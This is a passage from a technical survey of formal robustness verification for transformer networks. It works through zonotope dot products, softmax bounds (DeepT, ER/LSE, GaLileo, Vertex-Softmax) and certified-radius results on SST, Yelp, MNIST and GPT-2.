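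where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the $k$th rows of the two matrices. The same dual norm appears in the last step of linear bound propagation. If $A_k=(0.3,\,0.4)$ and $B_k$ is zero, the coordinate varies by 0.4 either way for an $\ell_1$ ball, 0.5 for an $\ell_2$ ball and 0.7 for a box. In high dimensions the differences are much larger. If a row has 256 equal coefficients $a$, an $\ell_2$ ball gives a half-range of $16|a|$ and a box gives $256|a|$.

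### Dot products, fast and precise

An attention score is a dot product of two vectors that both depend on the noise symbols. With ordinary symbols only, write the query and the key as

$$q=q_0+\sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad k=k_0+\sum_i h_i\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where each $g_i$ and $h_i$ is a vector as long as the query. Multiplying out gives

$$q\cdot k=q_0\cdot k_0+\sum_i\,(q_0\cdot h_i+k_0\cdot g_i)\,\varepsilon_i+\sum_{i,j}(g_i\cdot h_j)\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j .$$

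The constant and linear terms already have the form of a zonotope, but the quadratic terms do not. The verifier therefore bounds the sum of the quadratic terms by an interval, which it represents by shifting the centre and adding one new noise symbol. Both versions of DeepT's dot product keep the linear part exact but bound the quadratic part differently.

The fast version multiplies the half-range of each query coordinate by the half-range of the matching key coordinate and adds up the products. For symbols bounded jointly, it computes the half-ranges with the dual norm. Its computation grows linearly with the number of symbols, but the bound ignores any cancellation between coordinates.

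The precise version computes the coefficient $g_i\cdot h_j$ for each pair of ordinary symbols, so contributions from different coordinates can cancel before the verifier takes absolute values. It also bounds $\varepsilon_i^2$ by $[0,1]$, which is half as wide as the interval $[-1,1]$ for a product of two different symbols.

Take this example:

$$q=(1+0.1\,\varepsilon_1,\;1+0.1\,\varepsilon_1),\qquad k=(1+0.1\,\varepsilon_1+0.1\,\varepsilon_2,\;1-0.1\,\varepsilon_2).$$

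The $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ terms cancel, so the dot product is exactly $2+0.3\,\varepsilon_1+0.01\,\varepsilon_1^2$. The fast version bounds the quadratic part by $[-0.03,\,0.03]$, because it adds $0.1\times0.2$ for the first coordinate and $0.1\times0.1$ for the second. The precise version finds the true range, $[0,\,0.01]$, which is a sixth as wide.

The improvement takes much more computation. With 1,000 symbols and query vectors of length 64, the precise version needs about 64 million multiplications for one score. The fast version needs on the order of a hundred thousand additions, and it can reuse most of their results because a query's half-ranges are the same for every key.

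For a single product of two unrelated quantities, a zonotope is no tighter on average than the 2020 planes. With $x$ in $[1,2]$ and $y$ in $[3,5]$ again, the zonotope encloses $xy$ between $4x+1.5y-6.5$ and $4x+1.5y-5.5$. Its lower plane is the mean of the two optimal lower planes that Shi and colleagues had to choose between, so it has the same average gap as either one. DeepT's advantage must come from what happens when products are added, subtracted and passed on.

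One could also keep $\varepsilon_1^2$ and $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ as separate terms, which gives a polynomial zonotope. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) points out that multiplication is exact for polynomial zonotopes but only approximate for ordinary ones. However, 1,000 symbols have 500,500 squares and pairwise products, and multiplying two expressions that contain them produces terms of degree four. A transformer performs such multiplications in every layer, so an exact representation quickly becomes too large to store.

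### Softmax from score differences

The 2020 method bounds the exponential and the reciprocal in softmax separately, although the same score appears in both. DeepT avoids this by dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{s_i}$ before it bounds anything:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,s_j-s_i}} .$$

This removes the product. The term with $j=i$ is exactly 1, so the denominator can't come near zero and the weight can't exceed 1.

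Even plain intervals work well in this form. In the earlier row of three scores, each in $[-1,1]$, the two differences lie in $[-2,2]$ and their exponentials in $[0.135,\,7.389]$. The denominator therefore lies in $[1.271,\,15.78]$ and the weight in $[0.063,\,0.787]$, which is its exact range.

Linear bounds also improve when they are computed from the differences. When all scores are zero, the true value is 0.333. With the 2020 rules for drawing lines, the reciprocal's upper line gave 21.4 at that point, while the same rules applied to the differences give 0.87. The new bound is still poor because the differences cover twice the range of the scores, and the exponential curves more over that range. The differences also require more computation, since a row of $n$ scores needs $n(n-1)$ exponentials instead of $n$.

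In a zonotope, subtracting the scores first has another benefit. Consider two scores that share a noise symbol:

$$s_1=1+\varepsilon_1+0.1\,\varepsilon_2,\qquad s_2=\varepsilon_1-0.1\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

Scores behave like this when a change in the query raises or lowers its dot product with both keys by the same amount. The score box keeps only the separate ranges $s_1\in[-0.1,\,2.1]$ and $s_2\in[-1.1,\,1.1]$. These ranges allow $s_2-s_1$ to lie anywhere in $[-3.2,\,1.2]$ and the first attention weight anywhere in $[0.231,\,0.961]$, so a verifier using only the box could not determine which token gets more weight.

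The zonotope gives $s_2-s_1=-1-0.2\,\varepsilon_2$. The common movement has disappeared, the difference lies in $[-1.2,\,-0.8]$, and the first weight lies in $[0.690,\,0.769]$. This interval is about nine times narrower, and the first token always gets more weight than the second. The exponential is almost straight over such a short range:

$$e^{s_2-s_1}=0.3716-0.0741\,\varepsilon_2+0.0037\,\eta .$$

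The result still depends on $\varepsilon_2$, so the $\varepsilon_2$ terms in the attention weights can later cancel against those in the values, if the values also depend on $\varepsilon_2$. A bound computed only from the score box can't use this shared dependence, however well it minimises over the box.

Subtracting scores cancels only the linear terms they share. Each score's quadratic part is given its own new symbol, so the quadratic parts do not cancel even if their true values are equal. The quadratic terms grow with the square of the perturbation radius, while the linear terms grow only in proportion to it, so subtraction helps less at larger radii.

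### Using the fact that the weights sum to one

The verifier approximates each attention weight separately, so the sum of its expressions for a row usually contains leftover error symbols and may differ from 1. Suppose the verifier has obtained

$$a_1=0.6+0.1\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\eta_1,\qquad a_2=0.4-0.1\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\eta_2 .$$

Their sum is $1+0.05(\eta_1+\eta_2)$. Since the true weights sum to exactly 1, $\eta_2$ must equal $-\eta_1$, and substituting this into $a_2$ removes one symbol. Each weight keeps the same range, but the two can no longer rise or fall together.

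The substitution tightens the bounds on the weighted sum. If the two values are 10 and 11, the sum before the substitution is $10.4-0.1\,\varepsilon_1+0.5\,\eta_1+0.55\,\eta_2$, which lies in $[9.25,\,11.55]$. Afterwards it is $10.4-0.1\,\varepsilon_1-0.05\,\eta_1$, which lies in $[10.25,\,10.55]$. This reduces the kind of loss seen earlier with the values 10, 10 and 11.

The equation can also narrow the range of a symbol. Suppose the sum of a row is $1.02+0.04\,\eta_1+0.02\,\eta_2$. Setting it equal to 1 gives $\eta_1=-0.5-0.5\,\eta_2$, so $\eta_1$ can't be positive. The verifier then replaces $\eta_1$ everywhere with $-0.5+0.5\,\eta_1'$, where $\eta_1'$ is a new symbol with the usual range. This halves the symbol's coefficient in every quantity that contains it.

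DeepT uses the constraint to shrink the zonotope and then continues with an ordinary one. Keeping the constraint would lose less information, but it would produce a constrained zonotope, and computing even one range from that requires solving an optimisation problem. The verifier must compute a range at every nonlinear operation, and with an ordinary zonotope this takes only a sum of absolute values.

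### Reducing the number of noise symbols

Each approximation adds a symbol, so the number of symbols grows with depth. An attention layer of the size used in the larger 2020 networks, with 32 words, a width of 256 and four heads, computes 4,096 attention scores and 8,192 output coordinates. If each of these adds one symbol, the layer adds 12,288, not counting any from softmax or the feed-forward network. Storing one coefficient per symbol for every output coordinate takes about 100 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes at standard precision. After ten layers without reducing the number of symbols, the same table would take 4 gigabytes. In the 2020 method, each stored function has only 256 coefficients for one perturbed word, however deep the network is.

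This is why verifiers limit the number of symbols. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the usual remedy is to occasionally project some of them out using a heuristic. DeepT ranks the ordinary symbols by the total size of their coefficients, keeps the largest, and merges the others into one new symbol per coordinate. It also keeps the symbols in $\varphi$, which describe an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbation of the input.

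A small case shows what merging loses:

$$x=0.5\,\varepsilon_1+0.02\,\varepsilon_2-0.01\,\varepsilon_3,\qquad y=0.4\,\varepsilon_1+0.02\,\varepsilon_2+0.03\,\varepsilon_3 .$$

Keeping only $\varepsilon_1$ gives

$$x=0.5\,\varepsilon_1+0.03\,\eta_1,\qquad y=0.4\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\eta_2 .$$

In either direction, $x$ can still vary by up to 0.53 and $y$ by up to 0.45. But the limit for $x-y$ has risen from 0.14 to 0.18, because $x$ and $y$ no longer share $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$. Keeping more symbols therefore improves accuracy but uses more memory. If too few are kept, the zonotope gradually turns back into a box.

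The reduction also makes the precise dot product more practical. The dot product's computation grows with the square of the number of symbols, so keeping a tenth of them cuts it to about a hundredth.

### Radii 28 times larger, and synonyms at every position

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues certified average radii up to 28 times those of the previous state of the art, the linear-bound verifier of 2020. An improvement that large isn't possible for every network. For the three-layer Yelp classifier in the 2020 experiments, replacing the perturbed word with others from the vocabulary flipped the answer at about 15 times the certified $\ell_2$ radius, so no sound verifier could have increased the average radius by more than that factor. A 28-fold improvement is possible only where the linear bounds were looser, and the trend from one to three layers suggests that these cases are mostly deeper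 networks.

So the factor reflects both how badly the older bounds deteriorated and how good the new ones are. It doesn't show how close DeepT's certified radius is to the true robust radius.

The synonym test is closer to a realistic threat than a ball around one word. The attacker may replace any number of words in the sentence at once, each with any of its synonyms. If each word has three synonyms, there are four choices per position, which gives about a million versions of a ten-word sentence and about $10^{12}$ versions of a twenty-word one. A verifier can cover them all with a single region, using the smallest box at each position that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. A proof for this region holds for every combination. But the boxes also contain many points that correspond to no word, and they are large if the synonyms lie far apart, so the proof can fail even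 when every real substitution is harmless.

Bonaert and colleagues describe this as the first certification of transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. They report a high success rate on sequences where enumeration, which checks every combination, would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Enumeration gives an exact answer and remains the better method for short sentences. However, each further word with three synonyms makes it four times slower, while adding only one position to the zonotope.

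The result also goes beyond the 2020 experiments, which perturbed at most two words. When every word can change, both factors in the query-key products vary from the first layer on, which is where the links between noise symbols should help most.

### Zonotopes on GPT-2

Later zonotope work on language models covers other properties and pretrained networks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to fairness, mainly gender bias and toxicity detection. Like earlier work, it treats synonym substitution as the threat, since a harmless-looking change of wording might get a toxic message past a filter.

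The four named authors work at the Technical University of Munich, where researchers also develop CORA, a general verification toolbox that uses zonotopes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CORA came sixth overall and that PyRAT, a French tool that also uses zonotopes, came third. These rankings combine results on many kinds of network, so they don't show how the tools compare on transformers.

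*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to verify properties of language models. CORA propagates a zonotope of inputs through the layers and checks that the resulting outputs do not intersect a forbidden set. Such a proof guarantees an unchanged prediction only if the forbidden set contains every output that would change the prediction.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks a property close to classification robustness in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The property holds if the model's most likely next token stays the most likely when the input changes slightly. Next-token prediction is classification with one class per vocabulary token, here 50,257. The margin has the same form as before, but with 50,256 rivals instead of the single rival in a sentiment classifier. The property covers one prediction, not a longer generated text.

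The method builds its zonotope from the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each input. Computing this matrix for all 50,257 outputs would be intractable, so the zonotope covers only a smaller number $K$ of them. These outputs share noise symbols, so the common part of their movement cancels when the verifier subtracts a rival token's output from the leading token's. The method also works on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers, a width of 128 and 4.4 million parameters. There, the perturbation applies to the embeddings just before the first layer.

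On GPT-2, the check succeeded for 20 of 50 test inputs (40%) at a radius of $\epsilon=0.002$. The calculation includes a safety multiplier of 2, chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the check succeeded for 54%, but some of its answers were unsound. With a multiplier of 2, no unsound answers appeared in 450 tests, which covered 150 different inputs to the two models at three radii each.

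This method is not sound by the definition used for the other verifiers here. A multiplier justified by the absence of observed failures can still fail on an input outside the test set. Even if the 150 inputs were a random sample and the tests would have caught every failure, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2% (at 95% confidence). DeepT's bounds hold for every input by construction, at least in exact arithmetic. The 40% is therefore an estimate of how often the prediction is stable within the radius, and it isn't comparable with the share of instances certified by DeepT or linear bound propagation.

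"Large" here means the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the smallest of the four that OpenAI released, with 12 blocks and a width of 768. It has nearly thirty times as many parameters as BERT-tiny, but open language models now commonly have billions. GPT-2 also uses standard layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, and this division drastically reduced certified radii in the 2020 experiments. A sound zonotope for the whole network would have to bound the division 25 times in succession, twice in each block and once at the end.

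## Bounds on the softmax function itself: convex bounds and GaLileo

DeepT and the linear bounds of 2020 approximate softmax in stages, first the exponentials and then the reciprocal of their sum. In 2023 Wei and colleagues bounded each attention weight as a single function of all the scores in its row. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does the same with a different construction, but its printed formulas are not always sound.

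### How errors build up between stages

With DeepT's score differences, $d_j=s_j-s_1$, the first attention weight is

$$a_1=\frac1S,\qquad S=1+\sum_{j\ge2}e^{d_j}.$$

For the earlier row of three scores in $[-1,1]$, $S$ lies in $[1.271,\,15.78]$ and the weight in $[0.063,\,0.787]$.

A staged verifier keeps the tangent under each exponential from going below zero. Each difference $d_j$ ranges over $[-2,2]$, and on such a wide interval this rule makes the tangent touch the curve at $d_j=-1$. The tangent is then zero at $d_j=-2$, so the verifier uses 1 instead of 1.271 as the minimum of the sum $S$. In the next stage, the chord over $1/S$ therefore starts at 1 instead of 0.787.

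The first stage also causes a second error. When all three scores are zero, $S$ is 3, but the tangents give a lower bound of only 2.47. At that value, the chord gives an upper bound of 0.907 on a weight whose true value is 0.333. (The 0.87 given earlier is the height of the chord at the true sum.) With the exact range and the exact value of $S$, a chord over the reciprocal gives an upper bound of 0.701.

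The bound of 0.907 is worse than the constant 0.787, which needs no lines. This often happens when the score intervals are wide, because the staged upper bound then rises to 1 at the corner where the weight is largest, even if the weight is always small. Wei and colleagues measured the effect on artificial score boxes with 16 scores, each of which could vary by 1 in either direction. For small weights, the staged upper bound was on average at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant bound. With 128 scores, it was more than a hundred times as far. When the scores could vary by only 0.2, the staged bound improved on the constant.

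Tuning the lines does not fully remove this slack, because Ataei's analysis covers linear bound propagation with any choice of slopes.

### Curved bounds from the exponential and the reciprocal

Wei and colleagues looked for lower bounds that are convex functions of the scores and upper bounds that are concave. Two such bounds enclose a convex set, so a convex solver can find the global optimum over it.

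Their first pair keeps the decomposition into exponentials and a reciprocal but drops the requirement that every piece be a straight line. Let $\overline S$ be the sum with each exponential replaced by its chord, and let $\underline a$ and $\overline a$ be the constant bounds, here 0.063 and 0.787. The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds are

$$\frac{1}{\overline S}\;\le\;a_1\;\le\;\overline a+\underline a-\overline a\,\underline a\,S .$$

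The lower bound is convex because it is the reciprocal of a positive linear function. The upper bound is the chord of $1/S$ between the exact minimum and maximum of $S$. This bound is concave because $S$, a sum of exponentials, is convex and has a negative coefficient in the chord.

Wei and colleagues prove that both ER bounds are at least as tight as the staged linear ones everywhere in the box. For this comparison, they gave the linear method the best features of its two predecessors, taking score differences from DeepT and the freer choice of slopes from the 2020 verifier.

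### Log-sum-exp bounds

The second decomposition takes the logarithm first. The weight is $e^{-\log S}$, and $\log S$ is the log-sum-exp function of the differences, a well-known convex function. Drawing the chord over this exponential gives the log-sum-exp (LSE) upper bound, which is a weighted mean of the two constant bounds:

$$a_1\le\lambda\,\overline a+(1-\lambda)\,\underline a,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_{\min}} .$$

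The ER upper bound has the same form as the LSE upper bound, but without the logarithms. In the three-score example, $S=3$ is close to the bottom of its range on a linear scale, so the ER bound puts a weight of 0.88 on the larger constant. On a logarithmic scale, 3 is further up the range, so the LSE bound's weight is 0.66. Because the logarithm is concave, the LSE weight is never larger than the ER weight. Wei and colleagues use this to prove that the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound for any number of scores.

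For the lower bound they go back to the original scores and replace each exponential by its chord over $[l_j,u_j]$:

$$a_1\;\ge\;\frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j \mathrm{chord}_j(s_j)} .$$

This is a convex function of the scores. It is exact at every corner of the score box, because a chord meets its curve at both ends.

At the centre of the example box, each of the three chords has height 1.543, so the lower bound is $1/4.629=0.216$. The LSE upper bound there is $0.659\times0.787+0.341\times0.063=0.540$. The true weight is 0.333, and the bounds compare as follows:

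| Bound at the centre of the box | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.063 | 0.787 |
| Staged linear | 0.117 | 0.907 |
| ER | 0.117 | 0.701 |
| LSE | 0.216 | 0.540 |

No such theorem holds for the LSE lower bound in general. Wei and colleagues prove that a special version for two scores is at least as tight as ER. In that case, the ER bound is a weighted harmonic mean of the two constants and the LSE bound is their geometric mean with the same weights, which is never smaller. With more scores, either bound can be tighter. For example, if three scores are centred on 3, 0 and 0 and each can move by up to 1 in either direction, the first softmax output is 0.909 at the centre, where ER gives a lower bound of 0.727 and LSE gives 0.589. LSE is looser here because it replaces the dominant exponential with a chord, while ER has already divided that exponential out.

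A variant called LSE* subtracts the score with the largest midpoint before drawing the chords. When the first score has the largest midpoint, LSE* is identical to ER. When another score dominates, LSE* can give tighter bounds than both ER and LSE. For example, with scores centred on 0, 3 and 0, the first weight is 0.045 at the midpoints, and its lower bounds are 0.012 for ER, 0.029 for LSE and 0.036 for LSE*.

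Wei and colleagues tested how often each case occurs on artificial boxes, drawing 100 boxes for each setting and 1,000 points from each box. The LSE upper bound was about twice as close to the true weight as the ER upper bound, almost regardless of the number of scores. Among the lower bounds, LSE was best when the largest weight averaged less than about 0.8, and LSE* was best when it averaged more than about 0.9. ER beat LSE in a minority of boxes.

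The decomposition has been useful in other verifiers. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines it with polynomial zonotopes and keeps the noise symbols that the weights share, which tightens the bound on the difference between two weights. DeepT appears to contradict the paper's claim that softmax had no sound set-based treatment before.

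### Tangent planes, and the problem of products

A convex solver can use the curved bounds directly when softmax is the last operation in a network. Wei and colleagues tried this on an ensemble of five small networks for classifying MNIST handwritten digits. They bounded the worst average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how poor the predicted probabilities are, when every pixel could change by up to 4/256. The staged linear bounds gave 0.726 and the LSE* bounds gave 0.690, while a PGD attack reached 0.407. The LSE* bounds closed about a ninth of the gap between the linear bounds and the attack, but the time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

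The product terms around softmax in a transformer are neither convex nor concave, so a convex solver can't handle them without further relaxation. Wei and colleagues left tight convex bounds for products to future work. For attention, they used the framework of CROWN and DeepPoly, a closely related method from 2019, because the framework already had linear bounds for products. It allows exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per quantity, so they had to replace the curved softmax bounds with planes.

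The conversion is simple because a convex function lies above all its tangent planes and a concave function lies below all of its own. Wei and colleagues take the tangent at the midpoint of the score box. For the three-score example, the LSE bounds become

$$0.216+0.161\,s_1-0.055\,(s_2+s_3)\;\le\;a_1\;\le\;0.540+0.192\,s_1-0.096\,(s_2+s_3).$$

These planes still treat softmax as one function, since linearisation happens only at the end, but they lose accuracy away from the midpoint. At the corner $(-1,1,1)$ the lower plane drops to $-0.055$, although the weight there is 0.063 and the curved bound is exact. The same loss occurred on the artificial boxes for upper bounds on large weights and lower bounds on small ones, where the planes' average error stayed above roughly 0.3 times that of the constant bound, while the curved bounds' error fell much further.

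### Results on MNIST and SST-2, 2023

The attention networks in these experiments were tiny. For MNIST, a fully connected layer with ReLU turns the image into 16, 144 or 256 numbers, which the network regroups into two tokens of length 8, four of length 36 or four of length 64. One attention layer with two, three or four heads follows, and then a fully connected output layer. The networks have no normalisation layers. The first layer mixes all the pixels, so the tokens are not image patches.

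Wei and colleagues trained these networks on adversarial examples found by PGD attacks, which usually makes a network more robust. They tested the first 500 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ ball on pixels, and certified these percentages:

| Network (accuracy) | Radius | Staged linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
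| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Big (99.0%) | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Big | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

Changing only the softmax bound more than doubled the count for the medium network at 5/256, which is strong evidence that the staged bound was the weak point there. LSE* had the best result in every row. ER beat LSE in some rows, including all those for the small network, and LSE beat ER in others. The small network has only two tokens, so the two-score LSE bound, which provably dominates ER, would have applied. That bound would have made the LSE and LSE* columns identical, but they differ, so Wei and colleagues apparently used the general formulas.

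The table's percentages work out to 1,803 certified instances out of 4,500 for the staged bound and 2,837 for LSE*, but in the text Wei and colleagues give 2,572 for LSE* and 2,628 for all four methods combined. They also note that LSE proved a few instances that LSE* could not, so it may be worth running more than one bound.

The results include no attack on the attention networks, so the only upper bound on these counts is the clean accuracy, and it is unclear how many of the big network's failures at 6/256 come from loose bounds and how many from real adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues later reran these models with GenBaB in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound*.

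The text experiment used SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The network embeds 50 word positions in 16 dimensions each, compresses these embeddings into 16 numbers and splits those into two tokens of length 8. Attention therefore compares two groups of hidden units, not words. Wei and colleagues again trained the network adversarially, and its accuracy is about 75%. They perturbed the sentence's embedding within $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.02 to 0.16.

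| Radius | Staged linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.06 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 57.4 |
| 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

The largest gain at any radius was 2.2 percentage points. Softmax seems to contribute little of the looseness in this network, though without an attack one can't tell how much of it was removable. Each softmax row in these networks has at most four scores, so the experiments don't cover long rows, where the staged bound performed worst on the artificial boxes.

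### How GaLileo builds its planes

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier verifiers ignore dependencies among the inputs of softmax. A staged verifier bounds each exponential above and below with lines chosen using only the interval of that one score or difference. But the effect of one score on an attention weight depends on the other scores. If another token takes nearly all the weight, a small increase in the first score barely changes the weights.

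GaLileo accounts for this interaction when it chooses slopes. It starts from the score box, so it doesn't use the information a zonotope holds about how scores move together. The verifier recovers some of that information later, when it replaces the scores in its planes with linear functions of the input.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as the first linear relaxation for functions of $n$ variables such as softmax. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had published tangent planes, which are also linear bounds on softmax in all the scores at once.

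As each score varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, and a verifier usually treats such a curve differently depending on whether the interval covers its convex part, its concave part or both. With $n$ scores, this could mean $3^n$ combinations of cases, which GaLileo reduces to $2n$ by finding each slope separately.

The first step is to flip the signs of all scores except the first, setting $x_1=s_1$ and $x_j=-s_j$ for the others. The first weight then rises with every coordinate, so it is smallest at the lowest corner $l$ of the box and largest at the highest corner $u$. The lower plane starts at the true value at $l$:

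$$a_1(l)+\sum_j\alpha_j\,(x_j-l_j).$$

GaLileo computes $\alpha_j$ from the edge of the box along which only $x_j$ changes. It takes the smaller of the weight's slope at $l$ and its average slope over the whole edge. The upper plane starts at $u$ and uses the same rule for the edges that meet there. Computing each slope takes only a few evaluations of softmax.

For three scores in $[-1,1]$, GaLileo's lower and upper planes are both valid and give 0.166 and 0.452 at the centre of the box. The LSE tangents give 0.216 and 0.540 there, so GaLileo's lower plane is looser at that point and its upper plane is tighter.

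On other boxes these bounds are not sound. For example, suppose a row has two scores, with $s_1$ in $[0,1]$ and $s_2$ in $[-1,0]$. The first weight is lowest when both scores are zero, where it equals 0.5. Raising $s_1$ to 1 or lowering $s_2$ to $-1$ adds 0.231 if the other score stays at zero. The lower plane adds both gains and reaches 0.962 at the opposite corner, which is above the true weight of 0.881. The more cautious general formula in the same paper gives 0.893 there, which is also too high.

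The mistake is in the proof, which calculates the gain from each coordinate as if all the others were still at the lowest corner. Near a weight of 1, a second change adds less than it would alone. The upper plane has the same problem in reverse. For three scores in $[-0.1,0.1]$, it passes just below the true weight at the centre of the box (0.3327 against 0.3333).

The violations may be small in practice, and Zhang and colleagues may have programmed something different from what they printed. Checking this would require their code. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that it is not public, so they had to write a GaLileo-style baseline for their own comparison. They replace bounds of this kind, and those of Wei and colleagues, with an exact minimum over the score box. Until someone can check the code, GaLileo's certified radii are provisional, because some may be larger than a sound verifier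 could prove.

### GaLileo's radii and times, 2024

The main experiments repeat the 2020 design on deeper networks, again without the division in layer normalisation and with ten test sentences per network. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers of 3, 6 and 12 layers on SST and Yelp, with widths from 128 to 512. These are average certified radii for one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm, with the average time per word:

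| Dataset, layers, width | 2020 method | GaLileo | Ratio | Time, 2020 method | Time, GaLileo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3, 128 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.03 | 5.9 s | 5.8 s |
| SST, 6, 128 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.34 | 15.9 s | 16.0 s |
| SST, 12, 128 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.27 | 53.8 s | 52.5 s |
| Yelp, 3, 128 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.32 | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Yelp, 6, 128 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45 | 26.8 s | 22.2 s |
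| Yelp, 6, 256 | 0.0054 | 0.012 | 2.22 | 23.7 s | 20.4 s |

The new planes need no extra time, but most of the gains are modest. The largest improvement given in the abstract is 3.24 times, while the largest ratio to the 2020 method in the published tables is 2.91. The radius still falls sharply with depth, by a factor of about 70 between 3 and 12 layers on SST at width 128, compared with about 90 for the 2020 method. The advantage didn't grow steadily with sentence length, even though longer sentences have more scores in each row.

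In another test, Zhang and colleagues perturbed several words at once, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST network, the $\ell_2$ radius fell from 0.149 for two words to 0.047 for five. For small vision transformers on MNIST, the average $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.00068 with two layers and 0.0000098 with four. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the two-layer radius is about a sixth of one brightness step.

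To compare with DeepT, they put their softmax bound into a zonotope verifier, which restricts the construction because the two planes must be parallel. On Yelp networks of width 128, their verifier's $\ell_2$ radius was 0.216 against DeepT's 0.194 with three layers, 0.078 against 0.088 with six, and 0.068 against 0.025 with twelve. It took about half as long as DeepT in each case.

GaLileo certified a radius of 0.0081 on a six-layer Yelp network using ordinary linear bounds. DeepT's radius for a network of the same depth and width is about eleven times as large. If the two networks are the same, switching from linear bounds to zonotopes increased the certified radius far more at that depth than improving the softmax planes did.

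Later work by some of the same researchers also found larger gains outside softmax. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DROWN*, tightened the bounds on ReLU. Their verifier carries two pairs of linear bounds through the network, one with zero as the lower line for each uncertain ReLU and one with the ReLU's input, and it keeps the tighter interval at each step. They ran four verifiers on one three-layer network for each dataset, again with one perturbed word in the $\ell_2$ norm:

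| Verifier | SST radius | Yelp radius | SST time | SST memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.328 | 0.137 | 3.7 s | 0.54 GB |
| DeepT | 0.330 | 0.186 | 25.4 s | 3.9 GB |
| GaLileo | 0.337 | 0.181 | 3.7 s | 0.54 GB |
| DROWN | 0.569 | 0.638 | 5.9 s | 4.7 GB |

On SST, GaLileo's softmax planes added 3% to the radius of the 2020 method, and DROWN's radius was 73% larger. But DROWN needed nearly nine times as much memory, and the tables include no attack results to limit how much larger the certified radii could be. In a synonym test on 135 SST sentences, where every word could change, the 2020 method and GaLileo each certified 133 sentences and DROWN certified 134.

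## Exact minimisation over a box of attention scores: Vertex-Softmax

The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues and of GaLileo enclose each attention weight separately. But attention uses these weights to average the values, so a verifier usually needs a lower bound on a linear combination of the weights. In May 2026, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi introduced Vertex-Softmax, which computes the exact minimum of such a combination over a box of scores with little more work than sorting a list.

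### From exponentially many corners to a short list

Take one row of $n$ attention scores, where $s_j$ lies in $[l_j,u_j]$, and let $c_j$ be the amount that each unit of weight on token $j$ adds to the margin. The coefficients $c_j$ are fixed numbers. Writing $y_j=e^{s_j}$ turns the weighted sum into a ratio of two linear functions:

$$\sum_j c_j a_j=\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j},\qquad e^{l_j}\le y_j\le e^{u_j}.$$

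Now hold every $y_j$ fixed except one, $y_i$. With $A$ for the rest of the numerator and $D$ for the rest of the denominator, the ratio and its slope are

$$\frac{c_i y_i+A}{y_i+D},\qquad \frac{c_i D-A}{(y_i+D)^2}.$$

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on $y_i$, so the ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant as $y_i$ increases. Moving $y_i$ to the better end of its interval therefore never increases the ratio. Doing this for each score in turn leads from any minimum to a corner of the box where the ratio is just as low.

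A box has $2^n$ corners, too many to check for a long row. To shorten the list, call the minimum $\mu$. Every allowed choice of the $y_j$ gives a ratio of at least $\mu$, and multiplying by the positive denominator gives

$$\sum_j (c_j-\mu)\,y_j\ge 0,$$

with equality at the minimum. Each term contains only one score, so the terms can be minimised separately. A token with $c_j<\mu$ needs its highest score, and a token with $c_j>\mu$ needs its lowest. This makes sense because the sum is an average of the coefficients, and extra weight on a token pulls the average towards that token's coefficient.

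The verifier doesn't need the value of $\mu$ in advance. It sorts the coefficients and tries every cut-off, with high scores for the smallest coefficients and low scores for the rest. That leaves $n+1$ corners to check, so a row of 49 scores has 50 candidates instead of about $5.6\times10^{14}$. Running totals give all the candidate ratios in a single pass, so sorting takes most of the time.

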